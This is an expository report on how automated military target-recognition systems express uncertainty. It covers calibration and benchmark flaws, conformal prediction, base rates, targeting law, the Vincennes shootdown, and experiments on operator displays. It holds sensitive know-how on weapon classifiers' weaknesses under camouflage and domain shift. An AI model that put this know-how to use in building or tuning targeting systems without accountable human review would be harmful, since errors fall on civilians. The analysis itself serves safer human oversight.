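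A low calibration error does not make a classifier useful. If 30% of the vehicles in an area are military and the software gives every vehicle a 30% chance of being military, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which vehicles are military. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting people in infrared images from a civilian driving dataset. The baseline detector had a calibration error of 0.46, so its confidence was off by 46 percentage points on average. A variant had an error of 0.04, but mainly because its confidence scores had dropped so far that nine in ten were below about 6%.

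Engineers often try to fix calibration with temperature scaling. They divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and they choose the temperature that fits best on a set of labelled images. A temperature of 2 would lower the truck's 84% to 63%. Scaling keeps the labels in the same order, so it cannot correct a wrong label. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) states that the method redistributes probability but cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. In the infrared test, temperature scaling left the baseline's error of 0.46 unchanged.

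### New weather, camouflage and a new theatre

A system that is well calibrated on one set of images may not be on another. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) credits Ovadia and colleagues with showing in 2019 that calibration gets much worse for popular methods of estimating uncertainty when conditions change. Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested several on photographs corrupted with noise, blur and other effects, and the calibration error of every method, including the paper's own, rose steadily as the corruption got worse.

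A calibration correction fitted on one dataset can do harm on another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from one dataset and applied them to another. The average calibration error did not consistently improve, and confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings. The temperatures were below 1, which pushes scores towards the extremes for wrong answers as well as right ones.

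Calibration can remain good in bad weather. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) describes a method for mapping land from combined optical and radar images that stayed close to calibrated even in cloudy regions, probably because its designers built it for cloud and included radar, which penetrates cloud. Preparing a targeting system for camouflage that an enemy has not yet used is harder.

Most recent public tests on military vehicles report accuracy but not calibration, and the best-known accuracy figure is misleading. It comes from MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that US defence agencies released in the late 1990s. MSTAR has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years, and networks have scored about 99% on it for several years. Shaya reproduced a score of 99.1%, then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on what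 was left. It still scored 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%. The network could tell the vehicles apart by the ground around them, a problem researchers had warned about in 2004 and 2005. A 99% score on MSTAR is therefore no guide to performance in a war.

Shaya then tested the network on new scenes, using the newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types. Accuracy was 96.8% in the scenes the network had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors.

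Similar problems arise with ordinary cameras. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, ran several of the most recent tests on military vehicles. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) applied one classifier to images of vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second, which was of poor quality, and 88% on the third. The average would have misled an operator about the classifier's accuracy on each video.

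In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on uncamouflaged vehicles and then tested it on vehicles under branches, netting and special covers. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects, outlining them and naming them correctly, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Adding artificially camouflaged images to the training set raised it to 69.9. The photographs were mostly close-ups of plainly visible vehicles, so the camouflage mainly caused the detector to misidentify which vehicle it was.

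A buyer who compares vehicle classifiers only on clean photographs may choose the one that loses more of its accuracy when snow hides part of the image. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, August 2025) tested models on clean and partly covered photographs of 18 vehicle classes. The best model was 88.5% accurate on the clean photographs. Extra training on military vehicles raised one model's clean accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the share of its clean accuracy that it kept under simulated snow, averaged over all amounts of snow, fell from 54% to 36%. The type of obstruction also mattered. With about 80% of the image hidden, another model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy under solid bars and 60 under simulated rain.

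The lowest figures come from *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). European defence companies and research institutes tested publicly available detectors on new military footage that no public model could have trained on. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3% at finding people and vehicles. On small objects seen from the air, none reached 10% under a stricter scoring rule. But these detectors had been trained on civilian images, and the scoring penalised boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel. Armies presumably have better systems trained on secret data, but outsiders cannot check their accuracy.

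### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

One remedy replaces the single label with a list. Conformal prediction, which Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain in detail, gives a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. A common version goes like this:

1. Engineers set aside labelled images that the classifier did not train on, say 99 of them.
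2. For each image they compute how badly the classifier did, for example 100% minus the confidence it gave to the true label. A classifier that gave the true label 70% gets a score of 30.
3. They sort the 99 scores from best to worst and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 85.
4. For a new image, the software lists every label whose score would be 85 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 15%.

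If the system gives a new vehicle a 50% chance of being a military truck, 35% a civilian truck, 10% a bus and 5% a tank, the list is "military truck or civilian truck", and a longer list would mean more doubt. The operator learns that the picture is not enough to tell whether the vehicle is military or civilian, which is the one distinction that matters.

The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and when it does, the true label is on the list.

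The argument depends on the first "if", an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. It means that the order of the old and new images carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) states that the guarantee holds as long as this assumption does. Images from a new theatre, or of an enemy who has just changed camouflage, violate it. The software would still label its lists "90%", but the true rate could be anything.

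Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all objects. If 2% of vehicles are ambulances, the list could leave out "ambulance" every time one appears and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can set a separate cut-off for each type, but they need enough labelled images of ambulances. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the percentage describes the procedure, not any one answer, and warns that a version of the method that returns a single label can report very high confidence for an object unlike anything in its data.

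### Noticing the unfamiliar

A system can also try to detect objects unlike those it was trained on and leave them unclassified. The simplest method is to reject all low-confidence classifications, but this misses unknown objects that the system classifies with high confidence. *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025) adds a second network that estimates how typical an image is of the type the first network has chosen. The software multiplies the two networks' results and reports "unknown" if the product is below a threshold.

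The paper tested this on US Army infrared images, with seven known types of military equipment and four unknown types, including a pickup and a T-72 tank. The classifier named 82.9% of the known objects correctly. It separated known from unknown objects with an AUC of 0.90, which is the chance that the system rates a randomly chosen known object as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing would score 0.5. When the known types were all tracked vehicles and the unknown types all wheeled, the AUC fell to 0.79, while three other methods scored between 0.53 and 0.67. A different network design was slightly better at naming known vehicles but worse at rejecting unknown ones, so a good classification score doesn't guarantee good rejection.

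Someone still has to choose the threshold. A strict threshold rejects many real targets, while a loose one allows the system to label civilian vehicles as military. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that, with earlier methods for radar, the best threshold depends on which unknown objects turn up, and a fixed threshold gradually stops filtering them out as new kinds appear.

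Shaya suggests a simpler check that needs no second network. The system always has the angle from which it took an image, so it can compare that angle with the nearest angle in its library for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would catch only unfamiliar viewing angles, but it does not depend on the network's own confidence.

A targeting system cannot in general estimate its accuracy in a new place from its own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions about the new data, unlabelled images and the detector's outputs are compatible with more than one error rate. An army that moves into a new area therefore has to establish the correct classifications for a sample of targets by some other means and compare them with the system's.

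### When real targets are rare

Suppose a system detects 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. The share of flagged objects that are real targets depends on how common targets are in the area.

Take 10,000 objects, of which 2%, or 200, are real targets. The system flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. Of the 670 flagged objects, only 27% are real targets. If 30% of the objects are targets, the system flags 2,700 real ones and 350 others, and 89% of its flags are right. In general:

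*share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))*

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of objects that are targets. If only 2% of objects are targets, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of flagged objects to be targets. A second check with the same error rates would raise the 27% to about 87%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, so a person looking at the same blurred picture would not count as an independent check.

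This is the arithmetic behind the Patriot shoot-downs, and it also explains one way a well-calibrated system can become miscalibrated. A system calibrated at the front, where 30% of vehicles are targets, will greatly overestimate the probability that a vehicle is a target in a town where only 2% are, even if the weather, cameras and vehicles are the same.

A commander can reduce mistaken attacks by limiting where and when a weapon is used, even if its software stays the same. The law professor Charles Trumbull, in Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), imagines an autonomous weapon that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If it encountered ten buses for every armoured vehicle, about half of its attacks would hit buses. Trumbull proposes using it only at night, when buses are empty and parked,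 and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools. The software would still mistake 10% of the buses it encountered, but it would encounter far fewer, and almost none would have children in them. These limits work only if somebody knows where the schools are and what else is on the road at night.

### How certain must an attacker be?

The law of war does not set a percentage for how certain attackers must be about a target. Articles 50 and 52 of Additional Protocol I, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, prohibit attacks where there is "doubt" about the legal status of a person or object, and Article 57 requires attackers to verify targets. Trumbull, writing for Articles of War, a West Point blog on the law of war, holds that the law requires a reasonable assessment in good faith, based on the information attackers have or should have, rather than absolute certainty. Read literally,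 the word "doubt" would rule out nearly every attack.

Lawyers have tried to define more precisely how much doubt should rule out an attack. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) welcomed a change in the Pentagon's law-of-war manual that recognised a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack. The post also describes an earlier proposal to test whether the preponderance of the evidence points to civilian status and whether the officer is "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the law itself may require near certainty in some contexts, such as strikes outside recognised war zones.

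One reason to turn such phrases into numbers is practical. An autonomous weapon cannot act on the word "reasonable", so its designers will set a numerical threshold whether or not lawyers approve of one. If that number is written down, other people can test and dispute it. "Preponderance" also translates naturally as more than 50%, and a flag that is right 27% of the time does not meet that standard on its own. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* predicts that AI will make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective.

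Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a fixed threshold of certainty for attacks because they think it does not reflect how armed forces choose targets and fails to put into practice the balance that the law requires. A soldier under fire from a window and a planner who can watch a parked truck for another day should not need the same certainty, because waiting is much more dangerous for the soldier. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi takes a similar view of human control in *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), defining it by the kinds and amounts of uncertainty that are permissible and expecting these to vary with the weapon, its use and the values of different societies.

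A number could still serve as a minimum, below which nobody may attack and above which a person still has to judge. Somebody would have to measure the share of flagged objects that are real targets in that area at that time, and the minimum would have to apply to that share, not to the confidence score on the screen. Even then, staff who know that 80% is the lowest figure allowed may treat 81% as approval to attack. Press accounts from Gaza also describe numerical thresholds that commanders could change.

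## How to show uncertainty so that the operator uses it

A well-measured error rate helps only if the operator sees it in a form that changes what they do. Designers choose whether to show the machine's overall reliability or its confidence in the current case, how to present the figure, whether to combine the evidence into one score, and how much of this information to keep on the screen. Each choice takes some of the operator's time and attention, and researchers have measured how much some of them take. Operators can also misunderstand the situation when the machine has made no error.

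### Correct data and a wrong picture

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its radar picked up Iran Air Flight 655 leaving Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* summarises the ship's data tapes, which show an ordinary flight. The airliner took off at 10:17, held a nearly constant heading, climbed steadily, and continuously transmitted an identification code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use.

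Inside the ship's combat information centre, however, several people reported a Mode II signal, a military type, with a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. None of the data recorders had picked one up. The crew also concluded that the aircraft was flying at fighter speed and descending, possibly to attack. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles. They destroyed it nine miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, and all 290 people on board died. Seconds before the launch, the crew of another American ship, the USS Sides, had identified the aircraft as non-hostile and turned to other things.

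The wrong picture outlasted the attack. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated much of it in public. Rear Admiral William Fogarty then led the official investigation, and Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* set the two accounts side by side:

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
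| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Flight path | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Part of the explanation is where the data appeared. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the large screens Rogers was probably watching would not have shown speed or altitude. The radar operators had those figures on their own consoles, and it was unclear whether they had passed them on. Rogers therefore depended on what people called out during a gun battle. A plot on the captain's screen of the aircraft's altitude over the previous few minutes would have shown the climb without anyone having to remember and compare readings. Frightened people can misread a plot too, but the mistake would have been harder to make and easier for someone else to catch.

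Crowe explained the decision by telling reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. On that reasoning, missing information counts in favour of firing, so a display of uncertainty would not have helped a captain who read "unknown" as "probably hostile".

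### Overall reliability, or confidence in this case

An "unknown" result is also the central problem for combat identification aids, which infantry use to avoid shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the aid reports "unknown", and the person in the sights may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

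In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated aid of this kind. The aid's reliability varied during the experiment, and the researchers told only half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how much the aid shifted a person's readiness to shoot. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their reliance to it more appropriately than the others did.

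Operators can learn an overall figure like this before an attack, so it takes almost no time during one. But the figure is the same for every target, so it cannot help them decide which recommendation to check, and a high figure may even discourage checking. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which people learned before each block of trials how reliable the coming advice would be. A more detailed display of the software's reasoning helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the software was less reliable, but it did not stop them from accepting mistakes when they believed the software was highly reliable.

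The best evidence for showing confidence case by case comes from pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a decision aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised how to handle it. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated graph of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

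As a side effect, the graph led many pilots to adopt a rule of rejecting all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right, which is an example of algorithm aversion.

A larger experiment found no net benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. For 67 of them, the software also showed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students knew that the words meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the software was right at exactly those rates.

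All the students also worked with two versions of the display. The plain one showed how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The detailed one also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had included, so students could spot any it had missed.

| Display | Confidence label | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Time for a correct decision |
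|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 85% | 72% | 11.9 s |
| Plain | "Somewhat" | 85% | 74% | 12.2 s |
| Plain | "Highly" | 89% | 62% | 11.8 s |
| Detailed | None | 91% | 73% | 10.7 s |
| Detailed | "Somewhat" | 89% | 75% | 10.8 s |
| Detailed | "Highly" | 93% | 67% | 9.8 s |

The students clearly paid attention to the label, accepting more advice, right or wrong, when it showed high confidence. But the software was wrong in 25 of every 100 missions, and with the plain display the students accepted about seven of those 25 mistakes whether or not they saw a label. Their discrimination (how much more often they rejected wrong recommendations than right ones) was 57 percentage points without the label and 59 with it. With the detailed display, it was 64 in both groups.

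Part of the reason is that advice with a 60% chance of being right is still better than the alternative, so a student who knew nothing else should have accepted every recommendation. The label could improve their choices only by prompting them to recheck the evidence at the right moments, and this seems not to have happened. In targeting, wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly rejecting one are not equally bad. An operator may have good reason to refuse an attack with a 40% chance of hitting the wrong truck, even though the machine is probably right. A confidence label could then change the decision by itself, which it had little chance to do in the vehicle task.

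Unlike the students, the pilots could also watch the confidence rise or fall, see how the aircraft responded, and change their minds. An operator is in a similar position while the weapon is still in flight, if the camera is on the target and an abort command is available, but one who approves a strike with one click and moves on to the next is more like the students.

### Numbers, words, colours and pictures

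A percentage allows fine comparisons and lets a commander set a limit, but the operator has to interpret it. A word is quicker to read, though people may guess wrongly where "somewhat" ends and "highly" begins, which is why Tatasciore and colleagues taught the students what percentages the words stood for.

The numerical format used to express certainty may matter little. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which an automated aid helped people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, but none of these formats improved people's use of the aid. In other studies, alarms with three levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", did better than alarms with two, presumably because the middle level gave people a better idea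 of how likely a real problem was.

Colours are the fastest to read but carry the least information. Suppose a map shows vehicles in amber when the machine's confidence is between 50% and 80%, and in red above that. A vehicle at 79% looks the same as one at 51% but different from one at 81%. The designer who chose 80% has in effect made part of the operator's decision, and the operator may not know that threshold.

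A graph suits information that changes. The pilots' confidence graph is one example, and the altitude plot that the Vincennes lacked is another. But a graph needs more screen space and training to read, and it isn't worth using for a target that the operator sees for five seconds.

The wording of the advice can matter as much as its format. A status display tells the user what the system has detected, and a command display tells the user what to do about it. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared the two in another experiment on aircraft icing. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, nine pilots with a status display, nine with a command display and nine with neither. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those with no display, especially with command displays and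 in unfamiliar conditions.

This favours a label such as "matches troop carrier, poor image" over a command such as "engage". A command lets the operator skip the step from understanding to deciding, which is tempting when time is short, but that is the step in which a person would notice that the command makes no sense. The experiment was small, with nine pilots in each group, but its result fits the Patriot shoot-downs, where crews had little time to question a classification that called for immediate action.

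### One score, or the evidence behind it

A targeting system may combine a camera image, a radar track, an intercepted radio signal and an old intelligence report into a single score. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguishes four problems that a system combining such evidence has to handle. The evidence may be imprecise, or sources may contradict each other. It may be unclear which object a piece of evidence belongs to, for instance after two vehicles have passed close together. The object's true identity may also be missing from the system's list of possibilities. The article argues that the system should convey these uncertainties to the user.

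The model in the article's title makes it possible to keep contradiction separate from ignorance. Each source divides its weight between the possible answers and may leave some of it undecided. Suppose a camera's classifier puts 0.8 on "military truck" and leaves 0.2 undecided, while an informant's report puts 0.7 on "civilian truck" and leaves 0.3 undecided. (The numbers are invented.) If the sources are independent, the software multiplies the weights:

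| Camera | Informant | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military, 0.8 | Undecided, 0.3 | 0.24 | Military |
| Undecided, 0.2 | Civilian, 0.7 | 0.14 | Civilian |
| Undecided, 0.2 | Undecided, 0.3 | 0.06 | Undecided |
| Military, 0.8 | Civilian, 0.7 | 0.56 | Conflict |

More than half of the total weight is in conflict. To produce a single score, the software drops the conflict, splits the undecided part evenly and rescales the rest:

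*(0.24 + 0.03) / (1 − 0.56) = 61% military*

Suppose the only evidence about a second truck is one poor image. The classifier puts 0.22 on "military" and leaves 0.78 undecided. Splitting the undecided part evenly gives 0.22 + 0.39, which is also 61%. The operator sees the same score for both trucks, but someone should find out whether the camera or the informant is wrong about the first, and get a better picture of the second.

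*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for teams in which a few people direct a swarm of drones. The report comes from a Dutch project that develops such teams for soldiers and emergency services. It recommends that displays show conflicting data, ambiguous areas and the limits of the model's confidence, rather than smooth them "into aggregate scores or single colour codes". Longo argues that an interface determines what operators can notice and therefore what they can care about. For example, if the software averages out a reading that contradicts the others, nobody will ask about the people that reading might have revealed.

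Longo's report reviews philosophical and social research, mainly about civil disasters. It presents its design advice as working hypotheses and did not test any displays. It also does not establish what operators do once they see a conflict, but *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* offers some evidence. In that survey of 108 pilots, most of those who had encountered conflicting information trusted the officially certified instrument over an uncertified app. They acted on it because they trusted it, their training and rules required it, and it indicated the more dangerous situation.

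When readings conflict, it is prudent for a pilot to act on the more dangerous one, since that means flying around a storm that may not exist. For an air-defence crew, the more dangerous reading is that a missile is about to hit them, and acting on it means firing. Showing crews the conflict therefore does not ensure caution. They also need a rule for handling it, such as checking with a second battery before firing if there is time.

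An operator takes longer to read separate sources than one score. A sensible compromise would be to show the single score when the sources agree and the separate readings when they don't. The operator would then need the extra seconds for the first truck in the example, whose sources disagree. The second truck needs a different signal, such as a label showing how little evidence the score is based on.

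### A single label, or a set of possible labels

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list, such as "military truck or civilian truck", that should contain the true label, say, 90% of the time. Even if the lists meet this guarantee, people may not make better decisions with them.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment. Some participants saw lists of possible answers that were short when the model was fairly certain and longer when it was not. Others saw lists of fixed length. Both came from the same model and contained the true answer equally often, so the main difference was that only the varying lists showed uncertainty through their length. People with the varying lists answered more accurately. The researchers also timed the answers, since a list might speed people up by narrowing their search or slow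 them down by giving them more to consider.

The participants were not soldiers and the tasks were not military. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, arguing that the value of prediction sets for human decisions "remains elusive" because it is unclear how the guarantee relates to people's goals and strategies. The same 90% guarantee can lead to different decisions, because one person may treat the list as a shortlist, another may take its length as a warning, and a third may ignore it whenever it contradicts a first impression.

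The truck that a classifier scored as 84% military, 11% civilian and 4% bus shows the difficulty for targeting. If the software lists every label with at least 15%, the operator sees only "military truck". That list looks certain, but it leaves out the 11% chance that the truck is civilian. Designers could lower the cut-off for protected objects, so that "civilian truck" or "ambulance" appears even when its share is small. But more lists would then include a civilian label, and operators who see that label on nearly every target will probably stop paying attention to it.

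### Always visible, or only when needed

Even a brief look at an extra display lengthens the wait when recommendations arrive all day. In the earlier example of 40 recommendations an hour and 63-second checks, the average wait is a little over a minute. If a new display adds 10 seconds to every check, the average wait rises to about 2.6 minutes. If the display appears for only one recommendation in five, the wait is about 1.4 minutes. Showing the details selectively can therefore save a lot of time, but a person or the system has to select the right cases.

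The operator could choose when to see the detailed display. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this with the vehicle task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in one experiment with 73 students and another with 88. The software was right 80% of the time, and the students could ask for the detailed display on any mission. They did so on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, but 12 students in the first and 21 in the second never asked for it. Having the choice did not make students more accurate than a fixed display did, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload.

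The students asked for details more often on missions they thought were difficult, but hardly more often on those where a mistake would lose them more of their bonus (40% against 37%). A few dollars are a poor substitute for the lives at stake in an attack, but the result is a reason to doubt any design that relies on operators to look more closely when the stakes are higher. Many of the errors that classifiers make with high confidence are also in cases that look easy, so operators may not ask for the details that would reveal them.

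The machine could instead open the details automatically whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This directs the operator's attention to doubtful cases but may reduce it elsewhere. In the 2024 experiment, students using the plain display rejected 62% of wrong recommendations marked "highly confident", compared with 72% when there was no label. A missing warning could have the same effect as the words "highly confident". A trigger that does not depend on the classifier's score would help, such as a conflict between sources, an unfamiliar viewing angle, or a report more than a day old.

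Some operators may also work better with less information on the screen. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 24 US Army aviators by the Army's aeromedical laboratory. The aviators handled four tasks at once on a computer, and automation took over some of the work when their load rose. A display that showed the automation's state and reasons increased their workload and made them worse at monitoring the system, compared with a display that hid both. The aviators also understood the situation better, and predicted better what would happen next, when the display hid the reasons. The report recommends hiding such information by default and showing it only in certain phases of a flight or on request.

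### Does more information slow the operator down?

The army result supports the common objection that uncertainty displays take up time the operator does not have. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a paper on automated driving, cites research in which too much information reduced performance because drivers needed time to process it.

Several experiments found the opposite. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with software that recommended two plans for each mission. Each person completed three blocks of eight missions, and in every block the software's first choice was wrong for three of the eight. Each successive level of the display showed more of the software's reasoning, and the highest also showed uncertainty.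 People performed better with more information, without a rise in workload or response time. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which describes two such studies, adds that showing the reasoning raised people's trust but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. That is probably the right outcome for a weapon, since showing uncertainty is not meant to increase trust in the machine.

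In the 2024 vehicle task, students made correct decisions about a second faster with the detailed display when there was no confidence label. The display had already done some of their calculations. The students also became better at accepting right advice, but hardly better at rejecting wrong advice (73% against 72%). Rejecting wrong advice is the more important skill for an operator whose job is to stop mistaken attacks.

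These results may differ from the army's because the tasks differed. The students made one decision at a time with nothing else to do, while the aviators had to use the display while doing four jobs. A targeting cell with a single target and ten minutes is more like the students' situation, and a battery under missile attack is more like the aviators'. The army test also concerned information about the automation, not the identity of a target, so it does not prove that uncertainty about a target should stay hidden. Still, it is the only one of these display experiments that clearly used serving military personnel, and designers should not dismiss it because the student results are more encouraging.

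A better display does not make up for too little time to decide. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people did the vehicle task with either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. At 12 seconds, they used the software's advice less accurately and reported more workload. The detailed display generally helped, but not enough to offset the lost time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, from 2025, hurried people relied more on the machine when judging whether two photographs showed the same person. An army therefore cannot justify halving the time for a decision by adding an explanation to the display.

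A number can also suggest false precision. A display that reads 87.3% implies that somebody has measured the risk to a tenth of a percentage point, when the classifier may never have been trained or tested on this kind of terrain. Words and colours avoid the decimal but can be just as wrong, and their errors are harder to detect because nobody can check "likely" against a record of results. It seems better to keep a number and show where it comes from, for example "27 of the last 100 flags in this area were real targets". If the army has no such record for the area, the display can show "not tested here", which takes about a second to read.

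Some of this information belongs in training, not on the screen during an attack. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a preliminary study of tools that help pilots choose where to divert, pilots refused to work out how far to trust the software during an emergency and wanted to know beforehand that it was trustworthy. They also preferred a tool that unobtrusively pointed out relevant data to one that ranked their options. No targeting system can be guaranteed trustworthy in general, but an army can teach its operators where the system fails before they have to use it.

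## Cues that say what would change the machine's assessment

An operator who reads "60%, poor image" knows that the software may be wrong, but not where to look for the mistake. A counterfactual cue shows what difference in the evidence would change the machine's assessment, such as "without the tube on the roof, this would not count as a launcher". This gives the operator something specific to check. The experiments on such cues come from medicine and everyday tasks like guessing house prices, and their results are mixed.

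### The smallest change that alters the result

Counterfactual explanations began as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, with everything else held constant. The changed input should also be something that could exist. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a customer who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The customer can use this information without knowing how the bank's software works.

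To find one, the software leaves the classifier as it is and searches for a new input:

*choose x′ to minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* the changed input, *f(x′)* the classifier's score for *x′*, and *y′* the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The software raises the weight *λ* until the new score is close enough to the target. For the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results.

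Suppose a classifier works from measurements and gives a 9-metre truck with a 5-metre tube on its roof a score well above 0.5 for being a missile launcher. The score would fall to 0.5 if the truck were 4.5 metres long, or if the tube were 2 metres long. To compare these changes, the software divides each by the typical spread of that measurement. With a spread of 1.5 metres for truck length and 2 metres for tube length, the distances are 4.5 / 1.5 = 3 for the truck and 3 / 2 = 1.5 for the tube. The software reports the tube because its distance is smaller. Minimising this distance also tends to change only a few features, so the result fits in a short sentence.

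### A tube on a roof

Most image classifiers work from pixels rather than measurements like these. A simple substitute is to hide one part of the picture at a time and run the classifier again. In another invented case, a classifier gives a vehicle a score of 0.86 as a launcher. The score is 0.83 with the cab hidden, 0.80 with the wheels hidden, and 0.40 with the tube on the roof hidden.

The operator now knows that the classification depends mainly on the tube and can zoom in on it. If the tube is a drainpipe, the score of 0.86 is no longer a reason to attack. The 0.40 is the classifier's score for an edited picture, not the probability that a truck carrying a drainpipe is a launcher. That score may depend on whether the software covered the tube with a grey patch or painted in a bare roof.

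Hiding the tube shows what the score depends on. Other cues could show the operator what would prove the classification wrong, or what they would learn by waiting.

| Cue | What the screen might show | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence removed | "Without roof tube: 0.40" | Examine the tube |
| Evidence that would refute | "Open ends or pipe clamps: works truck" | Look for them, or ask another source |
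| What waiting would reveal | "Side view in 40 seconds" | Delay the decision if time allows |

Software can produce the "evidence removed" cue from the picture alone. To identify what would refute the classification, it also needs examples of harmless vehicles with tubes, which somebody must have collected beforehand. The waiting cue requires the drone's flight path and the last abort point.

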